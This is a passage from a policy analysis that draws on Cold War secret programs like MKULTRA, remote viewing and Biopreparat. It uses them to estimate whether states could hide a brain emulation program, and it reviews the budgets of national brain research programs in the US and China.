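| Known scale | Animal and human tests, some overseas | $300,000 at first, later 149 subprojects | One main contractor, several subcontractors | A state center from 1989 |
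| Oversight | None by Congress | None by Congress, few controls inside the CIA | A panel of outside scientists | A state committee, with the defense ministry and KGB |
| Outcome | Ended after the Korean War | No reliable truth drug, at least one death | No use in guiding operations | The state committee condemned the funding |
| How it came out | Senate inquiry | Press, Senate inquiry, records request | Public evaluation in 1995 | Russian accounts |

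### Truth drugs and MKULTRA

The U.S. Senate hearing record *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) reprints a chapter by the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s. According to the chapter, CHATTER began after reports that the Soviets had achieved "amazing results" with truth drugs. The CIA followed in 1950 with BLUEBIRD, which sent out interrogation teams made up of a psychiatrist, a polygraph technician and a hypnotist. The CIA's director approved $65,515 for the project, according to a document collection from the National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified files. The Intercept (2026) reports that 25 North Korean prisoners of war became the first test subjects for "advanced" interrogation techniques in October 1950.

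Officials knew their evidence was weak. In 1951 American, British and Canadian intelligence officers met to discuss controlling people's minds. They agreed that there was "no conclusive evidence" of revolutionary progress by the Soviets or anyone else, but still backed research on the grounds that "even small gains in knowledge will justify the effort expended". The head of the CIA's medical staff was more alarmed in 1952, writing that reports of communist interrogations made it hard not to become "rabid about our apparent laxity". Yet the officials then running ARTICHOKE (the CIA's new name for BLUEBIRD) had found no technique much better than the known ones and were still checking the claims about Soviet methods.

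LSD caused the most fear. The CIA heard that the Soviet Union had tried to buy the world's supply, and one officer later told Senate investigators that "we were literally terrified". According to We Are The Mighty's *Why the CIA once bought up the world's supply of LSD*, the agency authorized $240,000 to buy the supply itself. Neither side could have controlled the supply for long, because in late 1954 the drug company Eli Lilly developed an easier way to manufacture LSD. In a 1955 study cited in John Marks's *Search for the Manchurian Candidate* (1979), the CIA could still only "assume" that Soviet scientists understood the drug's strategic importance. The CIA hid its own research partly to avoid spurring the Soviets to start a program.

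Richard Helms, a senior CIA official, proposed the drug research program MKULTRA in April 1953. He argued that studying these drugs would give the agency new weapons and show what an enemy could do with them. The CIA's director approved the program ten days later and exempted it from normal financial controls. About six professionals worked on it at first.

For MKULTRA, the CIA hired outside scientists, most of whom did not know where the money came from. *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963), by the agency's inspector general, describes how foundations passed on the grants and concealed the CIA's interest from universities and hospitals. Researchers could publish their results as usual, leaving out anything about intelligence uses. Only two people in the responsible division fully understood the program, and they had written down little of what they knew.

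The program's worst safety shortcuts came more from secrecy and the nature of the research than from haste. The division believed that tests under medical supervision could not show how an unsuspecting person would react, so from 1955 federal narcotics agents gave drugs to people without telling them. In 1953, CIA officers had put LSD in the drink of Frank Olson, an Army scientist, who fell to his death from a hotel window about a week later. The CIA did not tell the Army that LSD had contributed to his death, and the Army later approved field tests partly because it believed the drug had no lasting effects.

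The CIA's inspector general found that the agency had no effective truth serum or knockout pill as of 1960, though he saw progress in using drugs to support interrogation. His report led the CIA to stop testing drugs on unwitting Americans, but a successor program, MKSEARCH, continued until 1972.

### Whether the rivals were ahead

The National Security Archive (2026) says the CIA feared a "mind control gap". John Gittinger, a psychologist who had worked on MKULTRA, told the Senate in 1977 that there had been no secret technology behind communist "brainwashing". By the early 1960s he had concluded that interrogators relied on isolation, prolonged stress and repeated questioning, which could change people's behavior without special drugs.

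The inspector general's 1963 report contradicts this. It claims "considerable evidence" that opposing intelligence services were highly proficient in the field, but its summary does not describe that evidence. Gittinger was speaking years later and had reason to play down a discredited program, but his account fits better with the 1951 meeting and the 1955 study. The advanced Soviet drug program was probably mostly an American assumption, although the communist interrogations were real.

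*Unconventional research in USSR and Russia* (2013) describes Soviet psychic research as part of a competition between two countries, in which each country's research stimulated similar studies in the other. In the mid-1980s the Soviet state committee for science and technology coordinated this work, with the defense ministry and the KGB taking part. A decree in December 1989 created a center for psychotronic devices. In July 1991 the same committee condemned the center and the funding of such research. Supporters and opponents of the research had often worked in the same agency.

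The Soviet Union had no equivalent of the Church Committee, so it is hard to tell whether its psychic research program was as large as Americans feared. A large program would have shown that Soviet officials believed in psychic powers, but it would have been weak evidence that anyone had them.

### Twenty years of remote viewing

The American remote-viewing program had more outside scrutiny than MKULTRA. *DoD Psychoenergetics Program*, a Defense Department document, lists an advisory panel that included the director of the Los Alamos laboratory and a physicist from the California Institute of Technology. *Summary and Critical Evaluation of Research in Remote Viewing* (Snyder and Snyder, 1979), a review delivered by a contractor, examined errors and misinterpretations in all the known American research and proposed better experiments. The government continued funding remote-viewing research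 into the 1990s.

At the request of Congress, the CIA then commissioned an outside evaluation from the American Institutes for Research, which asked two experts to assess the laboratory results. The statistician Jessica Utts thought the evidence was so strong that more experiments to prove the effect would have little benefit, and recommended studying how it worked. In *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, the psychologist Ray Hyman (1995) agreed that chance was an unlikely explanation for some of the results, but did not accept them as proof of psychic powers because the experiments might have undetected flaws.

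The institute found it easier to judge whether remote viewing was useful. *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995) concluded that remote viewing had never guided an intelligence operation, and the government closed the program. A small program can last for decades while experts argue about whether an effect exists, especially if nobody insists on a useful result.

### How much the programs cost

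MKULTRA's first budget was about one six-thousandth of what the Manhattan Project had spent by August 1945. The program later received 20 percent of its division's research budget, but censors removed the dollar amount from the inspector general's report. Surviving records show grants of $10,000 for field tests, about $40,000 a year for a Boston hospital, and $85,000 for a New York researcher. If all 149 subprojects had cost $85,000 a year for 11 years, the total would have been about $140 million, less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's cost. The actual total was probably much lower because many subprojects were brief, although a few payments were larger, including $375,000 toward a hospital building.

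The historian Alfred McCoy gives a much larger figure. FOIA Research, a website about declassified files, quotes his claim that "psychological research and operations" cost up to a billion dollars a year. That figure includes operations, so it does not give the cost of programs like MKULTRA. If most of the money went to research, however, the surviving grants would be only a small part of the total.

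Low costs help explain why weak evidence was enough. Ignoring what rivals do, a project is worth funding if

p × V > C

where p is the chance that it leads to success, V is the value of success, and C is the cost. In the earlier example of a crash program, success had a 10 percent chance of bringing a lead worth $50 trillion, so V was $5 trillion. A $300 billion program is then worthwhile only if p is above 6 percent. A $10 million study needs a chance of just one in 500,000. No specialist could confidently rule out a chance that small, and a rumor about a rival might be enough to persuade an official. A 6 percent chance is much harder to defend without good experimental data.

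### A rough base rate

A base rate requires a definition of what to count. One reasonable class is secret state research, begun between 1947 and 1991, on ways to control minds or use supposed mental powers that nobody had shown to work. The records described above contain seven examples:

- CHATTER
- BLUEBIRD and ARTICHOKE
- MKULTRA and MKSEARCH
- the Army's research on LSD for interrogation
- OFTEN and CHICKWIT, a joint project by the CIA and an Army laboratory to find drugs that influence behavior
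- American remote viewing
- Soviet psychic research

The two countries started seven known programs in 88 country-years (44 years each), or about one per country every 13 years. But the five American drug programs had similar aims and grew out of the same fear of communist interrogators. Counting them as one effort leaves three cases, or about one per country every 29 years. The rate also differed greatly between the countries, since six of the seven known programs were American.

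Much of that difference probably comes from disclosure. The United States had a Senate inquiry and a law that lets citizens request government records, yet even there much of the disclosure depended on luck. Helms had most of MKULTRA's files destroyed in 1973. In 1977, a CIA employee answering records requests found seven boxes that had survived because someone had filed them under budget matters. The records in them identified 185 outside researchers and assistants. If only half of all such programs become public, the count of seven programs should be 14, or one per country every six years.

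The known cases may also make secret programs look less successful than they are. An agency with a working truth drug would have had good reason to keep it secret, while deaths and abuses attracted investigators. A program that harmed nobody and found nothing might also never attract attention.

The share of proposed ideas that states fund is even harder to estimate, because rejected ideas leave few records. One exception is a 1952 CIA memo stating that the agency would "under no circumstances" use lobotomy or other brain surgery in operations. Sidney Gottlieb, who ran MKULTRA, nevertheless testified in 1983 that he remembered the CIA using research projects on psychosurgery. Choosing the Cold War and its two main rivals raises the estimate further, since most countries in most years had less reason to fund this kind of work.

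As far as the records show, none of the seven programs became a crash program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. This is limited evidence about how often one might. If each program had independently had a 35 percent chance of growing that large, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none did. With only three independent cases, a 63 percent chance for each would give the same result. These cases therefore support expecting small exploratory spending, but they cannot rule out something larger.

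### Small programs and emulation

Emulation has a much sounder basis than remote viewing, since researchers can at least check a connectome against the images used to reconstruct it. A government that heard rumors of a rival's emulation program could fund several laboratories for tens of millions of dollars and get useful neuroscience even if the rumors were false. A small secret program is therefore fairly plausible, alongside the brain research that defense and intelligence agencies already fund openly.

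Researchers on such a program might remain in public view. MKULTRA's scientists kept their university jobs and published papers, and a team studying how fish neurons learn could do the same. Outsiders might notice only an unusual foundation or a grant with no obvious purpose.

Expanding emulation research from a few laboratories to a $300 billion program would require a different kind of decision. Six officials could manage MKULTRA at the start, but they could not have hidden thousands of microscopes and their operators the same way. The drug and psychic programs never produced a demonstration that justified a large expansion, which may be the main reason they stayed small. Their record is therefore a better guide to what states would do before a convincing mouse emulation than after one.

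A secret emulation program might violate consent long before it turned into a race. It would eventually need human brains, and telling donors or their families what the brains were for could expose it. MKULTRA's managers deceived their subjects even though they had a small budget and no deadline.

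## Whether a state could hide an emulation program

The CIA hid MKULTRA, a small program, for two decades. A program that scanned and ran a human brain would be far larger, so a rival's intelligence service would have more signatures to look for. Signatures are traces of a hidden program that outsiders could observe, such as a purchase, a new power line, or a researcher who stops publishing. The most useful ones are those that few innocent activities also produce.

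### What each stage would reveal

Nobody has ever had to search for an emulation program, so the signatures in the table are inferences from the people and equipment each stage would need.

| Stage | Likely signature | Innocent activity that looks the same | How specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue preparation | Supply of freshly preserved human brains, gene delivery to living volunteers | Brain banks, gene therapy trials | Low, except for barcodes in people |
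| Imaging | Orders for hundreds or thousands of microscopes | Mouse brain mapping, inspection of computer chips | High at full scale |
| Storage and tracing | Exabytes of storage, thousands of proofreaders | Cloud storage, data labeling for AI | Low |
| Activity recording | Laboratory animals, electrodes, fast cameras | Almost any neuroscience | Very low |
| Model building | Neuroscientists and programmers in one group, few publications | AI companies, academic modeling | Low |
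| Running emulations | Tens of megawatts for each copy | AI data centers | Very low |

Preserving a brain takes a few technicians and common laboratory chemicals. Brain banks already collect donated brains to study diseases such as Alzheimer's, so a few dozen more would attract little attention. Protein barcodes would be harder to hide, because neurons have to make them while the person is alive. No medical treatment involves filling a healthy brain with random protein tags, so anyone who learned of such a procedure would have strong evidence of a mapping program. But the procedure could be done on very few patients in a single hospital.

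Imaging is the hardest stage to disguise. By one estimate, scanning a human brain in a year would take 16,000 microscopes. Chip factories buy electron microscopes too, but an order of that size would be hard to hide from the manufacturers and their governments. A state could be less conspicuous by scanning more slowly, since a 20-year scan would need only about 800 microscopes. It could also build its own light microscopes from cameras, lasers and lenses, which have many other uses.

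Compressed images of a human brain might fill 16-22 exabytes, or roughly 500,000 to 750,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, an order that a cloud storage company might also place. The proofreaders would know from the neurons on their screens that they were mapping a brain, but not necessarily whose brain it was or what the map was for. Recording neural activity would reveal even less, because a program would start with worms, flies and fish, and buy what any neuroscience department buys.

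At the last stage, an observer would see a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, the chips needed to store one simple human-scale model would draw about 16-49 megawatts. It also cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, so the building for a single emulation would look like hundreds of others. A hundred copies would draw 1.6-4.9 gigawatts on today's chips. Satellite images and power-grid records could reveal a site that big, but a company training language models would need the same chips, cooling and power lines.

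### Whether the combination would stand out

The early stages of an emulation program are neuroscience, and the last stage uses the same machines as AI, so these stages might not seem strange on their own. It would be much stranger for one ministry to have a supply of human brains, many microscopes and a large data center.

Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that a country has an emulation program at 1 in 1,000, and thinks each of those three things is five times as likely if it does. Finding all three would raise the chance to 11 percent if they were independent, but they are not, because an open project to map human brains for medicine might need all three. In the worst case, finding all three is no stronger evidence than finding one, and the chance rises only to 0.5 percent.

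Publication would help an analyst tell a medical project from an emulation program. A medical project has good reason to release its maps, so a country that ran hundreds of microscopes for years and released almost nothing would be hard to explain. But a careful state could release maps of mouse brains and hold back the human ones. It could also have one agency preserve brains in one decade and another agency image them in the next, so that the two activities didn't happen together.

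### Missing papers and missing people

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov detected the American bomb project by reading journals. He had co-discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and he was now serving as an air force lieutenant. He found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals and rightly concluded that there was a secret project, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. He had already failed to interest colleagues and officials in restarting nuclear research, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin.

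It is unclear how much difference the letter made. *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) reports that the government did nothing with the stolen British bomb report when it reached Moscow in October 1941. German armies were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. Holloway estimates that about a thousand people or fewer worked on it in early 1945. The Soviet government started a crash program only after Hiroshima, although it already had a correct inference and the stolen report.

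Flyorov's method works only if the reader knows the field well enough to see what is missing. Soviet physicists knew it that well partly because they had been working from the same open literature. Holloway notes that two of them used a 1940 paper by Rudolf Peierls to calculate that ten kilograms of uranium would be enough for a bomb.

Brain emulation is a small enough field that someone who follows it could know most of the people in it. Zanichelli and colleagues write that in a field of fewer than 500, any one person's presence or absence can shape its direction. But people also leave for ordinary reasons, such as a job at an AI company. If 10 percent of 500 specialists stop publishing in a typical year, that is about 50 people, and chance alone would often move the number up or down by seven. A secret program that recruited five specialists would therefore be hard to detect from publications,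 but one that recruited 30 would be noticeable, especially if they all lived in the same country or knew the same technique.

A crash program would have to train most of its own staff, because the one-year scan would need 1,500-4,000 people at its peak, several times the number of specialists in the field. Nobody abroad would notice the absence of microscope technicians who had never published. They would notice the absence of the senior scientists who designed the program, unless the state let those scientists keep their university posts and go on publishing, as MKULTRA's researchers did.

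### How the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best evidence that a state can hide a large scientific effort behind civilian work. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a new program based on genetic engineering to between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but the program continued until Russian President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to it in 1992.

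Much of the Soviet Union's bioweapons work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that the government created in April 1974. It employed 30,000-40,000 people. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences, and the ministries of health and agriculture. By 1988 Biopreparat also controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics, which provided an innocent explanation for its fermentation tanks and microbiologists. A state could use brain mapping as cover for an emulation program in the same way.

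Outsiders did have clues about the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, and Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on tainted meat. But American intelligence on the program in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", according to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas described in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The scale became clear only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. According to the Federation's page on Biopreparat, he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

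Biopreparat hid its size for about 15 years. Even after Pasechnik's revelations, foreign inspectors who toured four sites in 1991 found sterile tanks and laboratories stripped of equipment. Biopreparat's purpose is still unclear. Zilinskas explains that its own managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, and the official records remain classified.

A leak might expose an emulation program's work but not its aim. If a technician revealed that a laboratory was mapping a human brain, the government could truthfully reply that this would help patients.

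Most states would probably find it harder to hide a program than the Soviet Union did. Soviet scientists could rarely travel or emigrate, and they had no free press to take a story to. Emulation specialists in most countries can travel, emigrate and talk to reporters, and a program that stopped them would create another sign that outsiders could detect. But intelligence was weak outside biology too. Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* describes the American effort to monitor the Soviet atomic program in the 1940s as a failure at collecting, analyzing and sharing information, even though the Americans had just built a bomb and knew what one required.

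### A leak estimate

Pasechnik was an insider, and it is possible to estimate roughly how often insiders expose a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. If N people know it for t years, the chance of exposure is approximately

P = 1 − exp(−Npt)

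provided that Np is small. Grimes's full formula replaces Np with 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year.

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. One was PRISM, a mass surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The whole agency had about 30,000 staff, and the program was exposed after about six years, which gives p = 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives 4.20 in a million. A scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI involved at most 500 people for six years and gives 245 in a million. He used the lowest figure to favor the secret-keepers.

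| People who know | 10 years, p = 4.09 in a million | 20 years, p = 4.09 in a million | 10 years, p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 12% |
| 500 | 2% | 4% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 34% | over 99% |

A program with as many people as the whole field of brain emulation could probably last ten years without a leak if p is as low as Grimes assumed, but probably not if the FBI figure is closer to the truth.

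The risk of a leak also rises as a program grows. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* gives a version of the model in which the number of people can change from year to year, so the risk depends in effect on the total person-years of secrecy. An emulation program might have 100 people in its first decade and 4,000 in its second, after it hires scanning staff. At the lower p, the chance of a leak is 0.4 percent in the first decade and 15 percent in the second.

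The model's critics object mainly to its data. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three secrets came out, and that nobody can count the ones that never did. Leaving those out makes p too high. Grimes also counted everyone who worked at each institution, which makes p too low because only a fraction could have known the secret. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the headcounts guesswork and notes that only hundreds of people, or even tens, may have known about PRISM. With 300 people instead of 30,000, the PRISM estimate of p rises to about 409 in a million.

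Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so that study was hardly a secret, while exposing PRISM took careful planning and great personal risk. He also doubts that one leak is enough, since people often dismiss confessions and rumors. The original equation also contained an error, which Robbins describes and Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixes. The error affected only cases in which the number of people changes, so the figures for a constant number of people stand.

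Biopreparat provides a rough check on Grimes's estimates. Applying his method to its 30,000-40,000 staff over 15 years gives p between 1.2 and 1.6 in a million, about a third of his lowest value. A police state can evidently keep secrets better than his "best case" assumes. At that rate, 5,000 people would have only a 6-8 percent chance of exposing a program within ten years. But most of Biopreparat's employees probably did not know enough to expose it. If 2,000 did, p would be about 24 in a million, and 5,000 well-informed insiders would have about a 70 percent chance of exposing a program in the same period.

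These calculations are most useful for showing how much the chance of disclosure depends on the number of people who understand what they are working on. They cannot give a reliable probability for any particular program. They cover only disclosure by insiders, including spies such as Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, and leave out anything outsiders discover for themselves, such as Flyorov's inference from the journals. The total chance of detection should therefore be higher than the table suggests, though nobody has estimated by how much.

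### How suspicion could start a race

A government that saw no sign of a rival's program would still have some reason to suspect one. Suppose it thought there was a 10 percent chance that a rival had a secret program with 5,000 staff, and ten years passed without a leak. If such a program had an 18 percent chance of leaking in that time, the government should lower its estimate only to 8 percent. For a program of 500 people, the estimate should barely fall. But with the FBI value of p, ten years without a leak would lower the estimate for a 500-person program to about 3 percent.

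By the same calculation, the apparent absence of an emulation race today is fairly good evidence that nobody is scanning human brains with thousands of microscopes, but weak evidence that no state has a few dozen scientists studying the idea in secret.

The Soviet biological weapons program may have grown partly out of a suspicion that the United States was hiding one. In the late 1960s the United States ran a secret campaign that falsely implied it had a hidden biological weapons program. President Nixon publicly ended the actual American program in November 1969. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. They could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons, so the campaign's influence is uncertain. According to Zilinskas, another motive was that Soviet biologists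 had fallen behind in genetics and "played the military card" to get money for modern research. Neuroscientists who wanted better microscopes could similarly seek funding by warning of a rival's emulation program, and few officials could check the claim.

Suspicion would more likely lead to a small secret study than to a crash program. But the rival might discover the study, take it as proof of hostile intentions, and start or expand its own. Each government would then be responding to a real secret program, although neither had planned to build an emulation when the suspicion began.

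### What openness and inspection could settle

Inspectors could check a state's computing capacity more easily than what it intends to do with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes ways to find hidden AI data centers, including suppliers' records, infrared satellite images, whistleblower programs and visits to suspect sites. It also suggests that inspectors compare a building's plans with the building itself to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

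To check for an emulation program, inspectors would do best to count electron microscopes. At the rate in Wellcome's 2023 estimate, a country with 100 of them would need 2,400 years to image a human brain. Inspectors who confirmed the count could rule out a human scan by that method. They could also compare the hours each microscope had run with the volume of images the laboratory could show them, and ask which brain the images came from. A secret scanner that worked a thousand times faster would defeat these checks, and so would an undeclared site that inspectors didn't visit.

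Inspectors could count the chips in a data center, but they would need access to the software to tell an emulation from a language model. Few governments would let a rival examine the software on their military computers. A government with no emulation program might still refuse in order to protect other secrets, so the rival could not easily tell whether a refusal meant that it was hiding one.

Ordinary scientific openness would be cheaper and could start before any treaty. Laboratories could release their raw images along with the finished maps and accept foreign researchers as staff. Regular publication would give outsiders a record of who was working on what, so they would be more likely to notice if the papers stopped. Neither step would prove that a country had no hidden laboratory.

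## How governments describe and fund their brain research programs

Public documents show what governments want from brain science and how much they will pay for it, though they can't settle whether a hidden program exists. They are the best evidence on whether governments officially name emulation as a strategic aim and whether they raise their budgets in response to a rival's, both of which would be signs of a race. A state with a secret program would also have reason to keep supporting its open research, which would supply the trained people and basic measurements the program needs.

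### Four programs and their aims

The United States, the European Union, Japan and China all started large brain research programs between 2013 and 2016.

| Program | Dates | Money | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN Initiative (United States) | Since 2013 | $429 million in fiscal 2026 | Tools for studying the brain, treatments |
| Human Brain Project (European Union) | 2013-23 | About €600 million in total | First a simulated human brain, later shared data and computing |
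| Brain/MINDS (Japan) | From 2014, successor since 2024 | About 40 billion yen planned over ten years | Maps of marmoset brains, research on disease |
| China Brain Project | 2016-30 | About 3 billion yuan in its first big call for proposals, in 2021 | Basic research on cognition, brain disease, brain-inspired AI |

None of the four programs has emulation as a main aim. The European project came closest. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who conceived it, wanted to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer within about ten years. He planned to combine data from many animals and people, so the simulation would have been of a typical brain, without anyone's memories. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking the project's narrow focus and its management. The project then moved toward shared databases and computing services, and it ended in 2023 without a simulated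 human brain. European governments let the project drop its original aim after a public argument among scientists, which would be odd if they thought a working copy of a brain would bring dominance.

Japan's program mapped the brains of marmosets, which are small monkeys, mainly to study psychiatric and neurological disease. Its successor includes "digital brain" models for the same purpose.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the BRAIN Initiative, which published a road map for its next ten years in November 2025. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* lists the road map's four priorities: connecting the initiative's databases, developing treatments that target particular circuits, applying knowledge from animals to people, and using AI and neuroscience to improve each other. John Ngai, who directs the initiative's office,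 said it had collected nearly 12 petabytes of data in nine separate repositories. Wellcome estimates that the images of a single mouse brain would take up 500 petabytes.

The closest sign that governments were matching each other is the timing of their programs. The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project in January 2013, President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative that April, and Chinese scientists soon cited both when they asked for money. But new methods for recording and labeling neurons were making brain research more attractive everywhere at the time, so the dates alone are weak evidence of a race.

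### The American budget

The main US brain research budget has gone up and down, mostly on a schedule that Congress wrote in 2016. If the United States were racing, the budget should instead have risen as China's programs grew.

The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* describes two sources of money. Congress decides each year how much base funding to give ten NIH institutes for the initiative. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added a supplement and set its amount in advance for each year through fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. The 2026 figures below come from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), and the last row assumes that Congress does not change base funding.

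| Fiscal year | Base funding | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |
| 2027, if the base stays the same | $234 million | none | $234 million |

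Of the $108 million increase in 2026, $104 million came from the Cures Act schedule, according to The Transmitter. Congress added only $4 million by choice. Most of the increase was therefore not a response to China, even though it came after China published a national strategy for brain-computer interfaces in July 2025.

Congress's 2023 funding decision is more revealing, because lawmakers cut the initiative's base funding by $238 million when its Cures Act supplement rose by $298 million. Without that cut, the initiative would have had $918 million. Legislators worried about losing a race would be unlikely to take back most of the increase.

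The staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* in September 2026. The paper states that BRAIN Initiative funding has dropped by about 50 percent in three years and that the initiative's authorization will expire in 2027. The funding figure fits the 53 percent fall from 2023 to 2025 but leaves out the 2026 increase, which brought the total to 37 percent below its peak. The 2027 expiration could be mistaken for the end of the initiative. According to the NIH, the Cures Act money stops after fiscal 2026, but the initiative can continue for as long as Congress provides base funding.

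Congress had not settled the 2027 budget as of late November 2026. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations requested $468 million, which would more than replace the lost supplement. House Appropriations Committee Democrats report that the House bill contains no direct Cures Act funding. A Senate bill released on November 16 proposes $49 billion for the NIH as a whole, according to WWNR's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects*. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that lawmakers have frozen federal spending at the previous year's levels until December 11. If Congress only repeats the initiative's base funding, the initiative will lose 45 percent of its budget.

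Even the 2023 peak was less than a twentieth of the $15 billion a year that a crash program for emulation might cost. These figures exclude the brain research that defense and intelligence agencies fund from their own budgets, but they cover the open research that a larger effort would draw on. The neurobiologist Eve Marder told The Transmitter that many of her colleagues were "struggling to keep their labs open".

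### China's interest in the brain

Chinese documents contain much more of the language expected in a race. The most thorough English-language study of them is *China AI-Brain Research* by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2020. They read government plans, research centers' websites, and Chinese and English papers, including 12 by leading scientists that they examined closely. They also surveyed Chinese researchers in early 2020.

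They concluded that China was making a real national effort to "merge" human and artificial intelligence through brain-inspired AI, connectomics and brain-computer interfaces. President Xi Jinping praised connectomics in a May 2016 speech, linking it to the study of consciousness, the treatment of disease and the development of intelligent technology. Two months later, a plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, called for platforms to "seize the commanding heights of frontier research in brain science". The 2017 national AI plan aims for a "first-mover advantage" in AI and uses the word "brain" 27 times.

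The Chinese government has named brain research as a strategic aim, which is closer to the first sign of a race than anything in the BRAIN Initiative's road map. But it hopes to gain better AI. Mu-ming Poo, the neuroscientist who did most to shape the China Brain Project, wrote with colleagues in 2016 that the goal was to "simulate in principle the mechanisms and architecture of the brain" and so make a more general AI. Such an AI would be built on principles that all brains share, so it would still be de novo AI rather than an emulation of a particular brain.

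China's connectomics research was poorly suited to whole brain emulation. The Chinese Academy of Sciences began a brain-mapping project in 2012 with 600 million yuan (about $84 million) over ten years. Its leaders wrote that their goal "is not to describe all the connections and electrical activities of all nerve cells" but to learn how groups of cells in different regions work together. David Markowitz, who managed an American connectomics program, told Hannas and colleagues that, as far as anyone knew, China's functional connectomics relied entirely on functional MRI, which is too coarse for emulation. Other Chinese groups were mapping animal brains with microscopes, but mostly to trace where neurons run.

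The survey is weaker evidence than the documents. Hannas and colleagues invited nearly 850 researchers and received only 49 complete replies (5.8 percent), partly because the survey ran through the Spring Festival and the outbreak of COVID-19. About 74 percent of respondents thought brain-inspired AI would someday match human intelligence. About 88 percent considered foreign collaboration important to their own work, and 96 percent wanted international agreements on the safety of advanced AI. The respondents were not preparing to work in isolation, but researchers with military ties may have been less likely to answer.

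Most budgets in the study are modest, such as about $56 million a year for a new Beijing institute at full capacity. The exception is a "Brain Intelligence Innovation Park" that Poo's center set up in 2018 with a budget of $1.5 billion. Shanghai's science agency planned to add $2.85 billion by the end of 2022. Together these sums are ten times the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget and large enough for a strategic program, although the park's stated purpose is to develop technology from research on brain-inspired intelligence. Hannas and colleagues could not calculate China's total because provinces, companies and several national agencies all contribute.

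China has continued this research since 2020. In a later study of Chinese work on non-medical interfaces, CSET reports that China is still pursuing at least three routes to merging human and machine intelligence, including modeling the neural pathways behind cognition. About 84 percent of the scientists surveyed expected brain-inspired AI to have more impact over the next five years than any competing approach, but large language models, which do not model the brain's circuits, had far more. China's newest plans for the brain are mainly about devices.

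### A rivalry over interfaces

In July 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and six other government bodies issued *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry*. They want breakthroughs in key technologies and two or three industrial clusters by 2027, then two or three globally influential companies and a place for China at the front of world rankings by 2030. The other six bodies are responsible for economic planning, education, health, state-owned companies, science and medical products. The defense ministry did not sign, though CSET's translators say the policy encourages surveillance as well as medical uses.

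According to the Hindustan Times, China's 2026 five-year plan listed neurotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and fusion power among the industries of the future that the country will seek to dominate. Local governments have set their own targets. Anhui province wants to approve three clinical trials of implanted electrodes by 2028. China Daily's *Shanghai gears up to sharpen BCI edge* (2026) describes a Shanghai business park with a goal of ten leading companies and five to ten products by 2030. A state working toward emulation would instead have targets for neurons recorded or cubic millimeters of brain mapped.

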